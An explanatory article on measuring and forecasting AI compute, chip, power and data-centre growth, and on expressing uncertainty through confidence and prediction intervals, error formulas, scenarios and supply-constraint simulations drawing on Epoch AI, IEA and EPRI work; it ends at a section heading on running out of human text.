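# How forecasters should express uncertainty about AI scaling and infrastructure build-out

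## What do forecasts of AI scaling and build-out measure?

Forecasts of AI scaling and build-out estimate the money, chips, buildings, electricity and computing power that will go into artificial intelligence over roughly the next one to ten years. Scaling means growth in the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Build-out means constructing the data centres that house the chips. Developers pursue both because, so far, training with more compute and data has consistently produced better models. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that uses company filings, satellite images and permits to estimate chip sales, data centre capacity and the size of training runs.

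Recent growth rates for "AI" range from 17% a year for the electricity used by all data centres to fivefold a year for the compute used in the largest training runs. Both can be right because they measure different things, and a forecast is of little use until its reader knows what it measures.

### From capital to compute

The chain begins with capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the capex of the largest technology companies above $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise a further 75% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a wider count, in which worldwide AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product.

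A typical data centre with one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The total annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. In Epoch AI's cost model, it is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

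People use "a 1 GW data centre" to mean either a site that draws 1 GW from the grid or one that has 1 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates a site's peak draw by multiplying the power of its chips by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which comes to about 2.44 in all. A site that draws 1 GW from the grid at peak therefore supplies only about 0.4 GW to its chips. The $38 billion site has 1 GW of computing equipment, so on the same ratios it could draw 1.4 GW from the grid at peak.

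The amount of compute a given amount of power can support depends on the chips. Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, a count in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its power capacity was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute roughly quadrupled each year while power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

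The company then divides its compute between research, training and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the research and training half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but in each case most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

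Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Converting compute to money introduces a nearly fivefold spread, even when the size of the run is fixed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier models at about 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu assume chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and give ranges for price and for utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on these chips costs about $120 million. At 15% and $3, the other ends of their ranges, it costs about $560 million.

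### Why forecasts of "AI growth" differ

Forecasts of the largest training run and of one company's compute can point in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

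A single company's compute can also grow at a different rate from the world's. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Its compute had quadrupled that year while the world's had tripled, a difference that cannot last long. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%. After that, their growth would have to slow to the world's rate or raise the world's rate.

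"All AI chips" can also mean either chips sold or chips running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The phrase can also mean the total stock or the flow of new chips, which can grow at different rates. If the stock is 20 million and sales hold steady at 10 million a year, sales growth is zero, but the stock grows by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second.

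Sources disagree even about how much electricity data centres have already used. The IEA estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, whereas the Energy Institute, using data from S&P Global, estimates about 788 TWh. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes up to about two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which only the Energy Institute's figure includes. The rest probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate consumption more directly. A forecaster who took a starting point from one source and an end point from the other would mistake the difference between the sources for growth or decline in electricity use.

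Most data centre electricity still goes to uses other than AI, such as email, streaming and banking. In the IEA's central projection, consumption at AI-focused sites triples from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, while the total for all data centres doubles to about 950 TWh. A headline writer could therefore report either a tripling or a doubling from the same projection.

The largest discrepancies come from power that developers have requested. Texas had an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests by August 2026, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including overheads, if every chip ran at full power. Developers will not build everything they have requested. The IEA notes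 that they also tend to request a larger grid connection than a new site needs at first, then fill the building with servers over time.

Installed power in turn exceeds power used. A load of 1 GW running all year consumes 8.76 TWh, so the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 averages about 18 GW, well below the 30 GW figure for installed power. The gap plausibly arises because chips rarely run at their rated maximum, some of those sold by December were not yet plugged in, others sit in data centres that the IEA does not class as AI-focused, and the average over a fast-growing year is lower than the level at its end. Both figures can be correct, but a planner who took installed power as the average power used would overestimate it by more than half.

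### Growth rates in late 2026

The figures below are the most recent for each quantity. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026), chip sales from its *AI scaling*, and the two records for single sites from its *AI data centers*. The yearly rates for single sites are calculated from the published doubling times.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
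| Compute in frontier language models' training runs, since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Epoch AI, 5 November 2026; interval from Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Epoch AI, 18 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Epoch AI, 18 November 2026 |
| Compute of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× (doubles every 7 months) | Epoch AI, 11 June 2026 |
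| Compute of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI, 29 October 2026 |
| Power of the largest single data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× (doubles every 10 months) | Epoch AI, 4 September 2026 |
| Capex of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | Epoch AI, 20 May 2026 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5× | IEA, 2026 |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 1.17× | IEA, 2026 |

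Some of these growth rates are consistent with each other. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combined with capex growth of 70% a year, that means compute should grow about 2.5 times a year, which is the rate for newly sold chips. The match is partly luck, since capex also pays for buildings and non-AI computing, but it shows how rates of 1.7 and 2.5 can describe the same build-out. Similarly, training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year, which, combined with the gain in performance per dollar, comes close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

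Spending is a less reliable measure of compute when prices change. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, so part of the increase in Anthropic's and OpenAI's budgets went to higher prices rather than more compute. The budgets are still large. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

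The rate for newly sold chips has already fallen once, from about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. How far such measured rates can be extrapolated is a separate question.

### Who uses the forecasts

Grid planners need to know the peak load in a particular place years ahead, because power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres do. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Officials said the resulting pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term load forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).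 Forecasts can also affect household bills. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, but Ostrovsky writes that some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts more than the load itself.

Lenders care whether one company will be able to pay for its capacity. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped, so they were relying on a forecast of its ability to pay.

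Regulators look at single training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter duties to general-purpose models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At growth of 5× a year, the largest runs become ten times bigger in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover many ordinary ones. Which models it covers also depends heavily on whether it counts only the final run or all the compute used to develop the model, given the shares that Denain and Wu found.

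Forecasts of AI capabilities usually start from training compute, and some also include the compute available for experiments. A forecast of data centre electricity is a poor substitute for a forecast of either kind of compute.

### The terms that forecasters use

A forecaster's median is the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute OpenAI was using in data centres at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

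Epoch AI puts a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million chips around that median. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as a past growth rate or, here, the number of chips already in place. The chips exist, but their exact number is uncertain. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% prediction interval of 3 to 6 GW (an invented figure) for the largest data centre in 2030.

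People often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. The 4× to 6× range for training compute is a confidence interval for the trend, but individual runs can deviate from the trend, as GPT-5 did. A prediction interval for next year's largest run must be wider because it also has to cover those deviations.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for the opening dates of 50 data centres, about 40 should open within them. If only 25 do, the intervals were too narrow. A single late opening is very weak evidence about whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

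A scenario describes a path for the future under stated assumptions, with or without a probability attached. The IEA has four for data centre electricity, including one with much faster growth in demand from users and another with much faster gains in efficiency. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a named condition holds. For example, Ostrovsky forecasts that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW if the present trend continues to the end of the decade. If demand reached only half that because the trend broke in 2028, the forecast would not have been wrong, but a utility that had built for 100 GW would still have excess capacity.

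## How are compute trends projected, and how fast does the error grow?

Most projections of AI compute extend a past growth rate into the future. This requires little more than a list of models with their dates and sizes, and training compute has grown roughly exponentially for more than a decade. But a small error in the growth rate compounds every year, and other parts of the projection can also be wrong.

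### Fitting and extending the line

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster therefore plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the growth rate, so a slope of 0.7 per year in base-10 logarithms means that compute grows by 10^0.7, or about 5×, a year. The forecaster then extends the line to the date of interest and converts the logarithm back into FLOP.

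In May 2024, Epoch AI checked this method against GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year from that point gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and growth of 5× gives 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model at that date, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. This match is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy because the data behind the 4× and 5× rates included Gemini Ultra itself. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2× a year for notable models in general and 6.9× for the largest ones. Those rates would have put the largest model of December 2023 between about 2 × 10²⁵ and nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifteenfold range.

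The range is so wide because an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Take the current estimate of 5× a year, with its 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. After four years, compute would have grown 256 times at the low rate, 625 times at the middle rate and 1,296 times at the high one. A 1.5-fold difference in the growth rate would therefore become a fivefold difference in compute. Starting from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, the range four years later would be 1.3 × 10²⁹ to 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

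Even that is too narrow for a prediction interval, because it assumes that growth will continue at one constant rate, with no good or bad years.

### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the full error should be. They studied the falling costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, but the mathematics applies to anything that grows or shrinks roughly exponentially. They assume that the logarithm of the quantity, $y$, changes each year by a constant drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n$:

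$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

This is a random walk with drift. The shocks have standard deviation $K$, which measures how noisy the yearly changes are. Each shock permanently shifts the level of compute, whereas a shock in an ordinary fitted trend affects only one year. If a chip shortage holds compute down for a year, growth resumes from the lower level, and compute stays below its earlier path unless a later positive shock offsets the loss.

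The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. The resulting error has two parts:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The first part comes from getting the drift wrong. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by $\tau$ years, which makes its variance $K^2\tau^2/m$. The second part is the sum of the shocks that have not happened yet. There are $\tau$ of them, each with variance $K^2$. Adding the two gives

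$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

More data reduces the error in the estimated drift but not the variance from future shocks. These shocks contribute most of the variance when the forecast horizon is shorter than the historical record. At longer horizons, the drift error contributes most of it, and the forecast range widens faster.

Suppose a forecaster has six years of data ($m = 6$), looks four years ahead ($\tau = 4$) and sets $K$ at 0.5. If growth averages 5× a year, that much noise puts it between 3× and 8× in about two-thirds of years. The variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/6), or 1.67, and the standard deviation is 1.29. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, which is 1.65 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about five. The central forecast is 625× growth over the four years, so the range is 120× to 3,300×.

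| Years ahead | Growth at 4× a year | At 5× | At 6× | 80% range around 5× (illustrative: m = 6, K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 9 to 71 |
| 4 | 256 | 625 | 1,296 | 120 to 3,300 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 15,625 | 46,656 | 1,700 to 144,000 |

The result depends heavily on $K$. Lowering $K$ from 0.5 to 0.3 would narrow the four-year range from a factor of five either way to a factor of 2.7. In Farmer and Lafond's data, $K$ was 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data, with costs falling by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. Frontier training compute grows by about 1.6 a year on the same scale, so 0.5 may well be too low. That is a guess based on other technologies, though, and a forecaster should estimate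 $K$ from AI compute itself.

### How well the formula matched past errors

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they forecast costs from every possible past year, using the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. The main reason seems to be that shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that a year of slow progress tends to precede another slow year, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. When Farmer and Lafond added autocorrelation to the model, with a parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors fitted well at nearly every horizon. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the fit is not fully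 independent evidence. Still, a single number could easily have failed to match 20 horizons at once.

Short records require another correction because a forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same few years of data. The errors therefore follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. In the illustrative example, this raises the factor from 5.2 to 6.7. Including the autocorrelation raises it to about 11, although Farmer and Lafond's approximation is rough for so few data points. Given the assumed $K$, the factor of five is closer to a minimum than to a cautious estimate.

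The test has limits as evidence about AI. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones had improved. A forecaster at the time could not have done this, so the test probably makes trends look more dependable than they are. They also tested costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that companies choose to buy. In an appendix on solar capacity, they write that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. However, their results already include errors from several technologies whose trends broke, and forecasting still had some value despite those breaks.

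Agreement between two extrapolation methods is weak evidence that either forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

The best-known range for the power of a single training run comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit. It projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025. The calculation uses three growth rates:

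$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training compute}}{\text{growth in run length} \times \text{growth in energy efficiency}}$$

Longer runs reduce the power needed because they spread the same work over more days.

The researchers assumed that training compute would grow 4.2× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6× to 4.9×. They assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure averages two past trends in chips, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years from a switch to less precise arithmetic. They assumed that run length would grow by only 10% to 20% a year because they judged that the past rate of 26% to 50% could not last.

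They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each of the three rates and combining them. The median growth rate was 2.6× a year, the 10th percentile was 2.2× and the 90th was 2.9×. Five years of growth at the 10th and 90th percentile rates, from a trend value of about 80 MW at the start of 2025, gives 4 and 16 GW.

The range contains 80% of the simulated growth rates. This doesn't mean the real rate has an 80% chance of falling within it, because the simulation varies only the three input rates. If all three input ranges are treated as 90% intervals, training compute accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. The width of the forecast therefore comes mostly from a confidence interval for past growth, and Farmer and Lafond's work shows that this kind of range is too narrow.

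The projection, for example, treats its starting point as fixed. The largest run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, drew about 150 MW, nearly twice the trend value. Starting from 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW. The researchers had good reason to start from the trend, since a single record run is a noisy guide, but the largest run of 2030 may also be well above the trend. The median also depends on what "by 2030" means. At a growth rate of 2.6× a year, moving the target from January to December 2030 would more than double it.

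Each simulated growth rate also stays constant for five years. As an illustration, adding random yearly shocks with $K$ = 0.3, about the level of hard disk prices, would widen the range to roughly 3 to 29 GW. EPRI also says that growth of 4× a year must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s. Growth could plausibly start slowing in 2028, but none of the simulated paths includes a slowdown.

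The three inputs may not be independent either. If runs cannot get much longer, developers could build bigger clusters to keep compute growing at 4.2× a year, as the simulation assumes, or they could accept slower growth in compute. EPRI therefore also extrapolates past power growth of 2.2× a year, and that projection ends at the bottom of the range. An appendix uses direct measurements of the largest AI supercomputers, whose power had grown by 1.95× a year. From the same 80 MW, that rate would give only about 2 GW, so a reasonable alternative method gives a result outside the 80% range. Drawing more samples from the first model would not reveal this model uncertainty.

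Physical limits could lower the figure further. Epoch AI says that the forecast does not model supply bottlenecks in detail, and that growth near the upper end may not be feasible. The range is best read as the power developers would need if compute trends continued. The method does not give a utility enough grounds to treat 16 GW as a one-in-ten risk.

### Counting models above a threshold

The second forecast matters to regulators, who need to know how many models a compute threshold will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model is notable, roughly, if it is highly cited, widely used, very expensive, historically important or the best at something when released.

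The projection starts with the size of the largest training run in each future year. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one in about the same pattern as in the past. It draws the expected number of new models from that pattern and counts how many exceed the threshold.

Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios:

| By 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
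|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Each scenario also has an 80% interval, which covers only the other three inputs: chip performance per dollar, the length of training runs, and how compute is spread across models. The interval around 235 applies only if investment and the two model counts follow the median path. It excludes the biggest assumptions about the future, which appear only as differences between scenarios, and Epoch AI gives no probabilities for the scenarios. A reader who treats the shaded band on the chart as the full uncertainty would be badly overconfident.

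The word "median" is also a little misleading, because Epoch AI relied on sensible judgements instead of finding the middle of a distribution over all six inputs. It extended past trends, compared the result with forecasts from 13 of its own staff, and cut the projected cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion when the implied demand for electricity looked too high.

Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), gives a single 90% interval of 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 about a year earlier. The single interval is easier to use and to score, since the outcome will fall either inside or outside it.

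The same paper also shows that forecasters can avoid much of the compounding by predicting how many models will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models each year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. An error in the growth rate moves the largest run and the threshold together, so most of the error cancels out.

Epoch AI backtested its projection by fitting trends to data up to 2022, and separately up to 2019, and predicting the number of new models in 2024 at four high compute thresholds. The predictions missed by an average of 5 models at two years and 8.5 at five years. Those misses are not obviously small, given that the dataset had only 44 notable models of any size with known compute in 2023. The test also used a simplified version of the method that extended the compute trend directly instead of building it up from investment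 and chip prices. It measured the error in the central predictions, but not how often the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The backtest therefore supports the claim that the method gets the rough scale right, but provides almost no evidence about whether the intervals are calibrated.

### Which years to fit, and what drove the growth

The forecaster also has to choose which years and which models to include. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models had grown by 5.3× a year since 2010 but by 4.2× a year since 2018. The second figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used enormous compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 to 3.3× a year. Over four years, the three rates would multiply compute by about 790, 310 and 120.

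Each of those estimates has its own confidence interval, and the intervals for the first and last do not overlap (4.9× to 5.7× and 2.8× to 4.1×). A confidence interval is calculated as if the forecaster had picked the right data and kind of curve. When reasonable people could pick differently, the forecast should also include the spread between their answers.

Fitting a trend only to recent years avoids mixing old conditions with new ones, but estimates from short records are very imprecise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. Compounded over four years, that interval becomes total growth of about 5× to 19,000×. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test well. Using a long record is less reliable when the underlying process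 changes, and there is evidence that growth in AI compute slowed around 2018. A forecaster would therefore do better to show results for several starting years than to defend one.

Some trends also include a temporary boost. Compute for notable language models grew by 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, largely because these models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Once the largest language models had caught up, around 2020, their growth fell to about 5× a year. A forecaster who extended the faster rate would have overestimated later growth by treating the catch-up as a lasting trend.

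Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips (1.69× a year), longer training runs (1.53×) and faster chips (1.41×). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But very long runs aren't worthwhile, because a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months. If runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, as they have since 2020, frontier developers would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

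If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Over four years, compute would grow about 160 times instead of 625. That is below the range implied by the 4× to 6× interval, so the interval does not cover a known risk with an expected date. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that would take more money and power. The leading companies' rising share of the world's compute also adds to growth, and that rise cannot continue indefinitely.

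Construction times could also slow compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. Extrapolating OpenAI's recent growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and adding this assumption alone moves the date to about 2035. The estimate applies to a company's total compute, so individual training runs could grow faster than that total for a while by using a larger share of it.

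## How do limits on power, chips and data become a range?

A second method starts from the supply of power, chips and data, because extending a trend does not show whether there will be enough of them to sustain it. The forecaster estimates the largest training run that each could support by a given year, then takes the smallest of the three, because a run can be no larger than its scarcest input allows.

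In 2024, Epoch AI used this method to examine whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. The study's numbers are now out of date, but it is still the clearest example of the method. It covered power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable delays as signals pass through a model and between its chips).

### Four limits on one training run

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Those chips needed 27 MW, including overheads. If the trend continues, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Better efficiency and longer runs would offset part of that growth, as in the later forecast of 4 to 16 GW. This estimate assumes that efficiency improves eightfold and that the run lasts three times as long, so it would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly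 6 GW.

The researchers then estimated how much power one developer could get. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives 8 GW spread over several sites. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs turns the 8 GW estimate into a range of 2 to 45 GW.

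The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in the growth rate changes it a lot. The same calculation gives about 11 GW for AI if total growth is 10% a year, and about 59 GW if it is 20%. Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were then forecasting. By the end of 2025, the AI chips sold worldwide already needed about 30 GW.

For chips, the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Over six years, the low rate multiplies annual output by about 5 and the high rate by 64, so this input accounts for much of the final range. After allowing for competition between developers and for chips needed to serve users, Epoch AI estimated a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training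 run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

Data has by far the widest range, because the compute it can support rises with the square of the dataset. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each token and each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Under a common rule known as Chinchilla scaling, the most efficient model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. A dataset of $D$ tokens therefore supports a run of

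$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2$$

Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video, would be available by 2030. If compute scales with the square of data, this 50-fold range in data becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much text an image is worth, and the researchers considered values from 2 to 290 tokens.

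Latency matters because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another. A training run takes at least the time needed for one batch multiplied by the number of batches, and each batch takes longer with a larger model. Developers can use bigger batches, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point helps little. Epoch AI assumed that this point rises with the cube root of the model's size, and called the assumption speculative.

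| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Supply grows as utilities and analysts forecast |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production grows 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video can substitute for text; synthetic data adds nothing |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Useful batch size grows with model size |

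### From four ranges to one number

Epoch AI combined the constraints in a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers gave each input a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, using evidence where they had it and their own guesses elsewhere. They also linked some of the inputs. For example, they set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production, since heavy investment in one would probably accompany heavy investment in the other. The largest feasible training run was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with power the tightest limit and chips the next.

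Correlations between the constraints can change the answer a lot. Suppose each of four constraints has an 80% chance of allowing a run of a certain size. The chance that all four allow it is 41% (0.8⁴) if they are independent, but 80% if they always move together. A forecaster who finds that each constraint will probably allow the run can therefore easily be wrong to conclude that all four will.

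Developers can also spend money to loosen a constraint. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which a determined developer could afford. Epoch still limited power to the forecast levels, because new transmission lines take about ten years and often face political opposition. Its estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore a fairly cautious view of what is feasible, and well below a physical ceiling.

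### Feasible versus likely

Epoch AI concluded that runs of this size "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. "Likely" here describes the chance that the supplies will exist. Whether anyone uses them depends on companies' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which the researchers left outside the study. A forecast of the run itself needs both parts:

$$P(\text{run happens}) = P(\text{feasible}) \times P(\text{developer builds it} \mid \text{feasible})$$

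If the first probability were 80% and the second 50% (invented figures), the chance of the run would be 40%.

Readers can easily miss the difference between the limit and the central projection, because both come to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The projection starts from the largest models of 2024, which used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumes six years of growth at 4× a year.

News reports also confuse upper bounds with forecasts. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) that forecast chip sales could fill 207 GW of US data centres by 2033. It called this an "upper bound" that would apply "if there were no other constraints". Utility Dive, a trade news site, called it "a second forecast" and left out the condition.

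*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, states in its summary that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030", then supports this by arguing that continued growth "is feasible". Epoch AI moves from feasible to likely mainly on economic grounds. AI developers' revenues had been tripling each year, and a few more years of that growth would help pay for the largest clusters.

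The 2025 report projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Growth of 4× a year produces that increase in five years, whereas 5× a year, the top of the report's range for past growth, would produce an increase of about 3,000 times. Starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 1,000-fold increase gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 headline figure.

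The projection also depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI expected installed computing capacity to grow 2.3× a year and estimated that the largest training run was using about 2.5% of it. If training compute grew 4× a year and runs did not get longer, that share would reach 40% after five years. At 5× a year, the run would need more chips than existed. But *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of later Epoch AI data, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. If capacity kept growing at 3.3× a year, the largest run's share after five years would be about 7% with training compute growing 4× a year, and about 20% with it growing 5×.

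### When will developers run out of human text?

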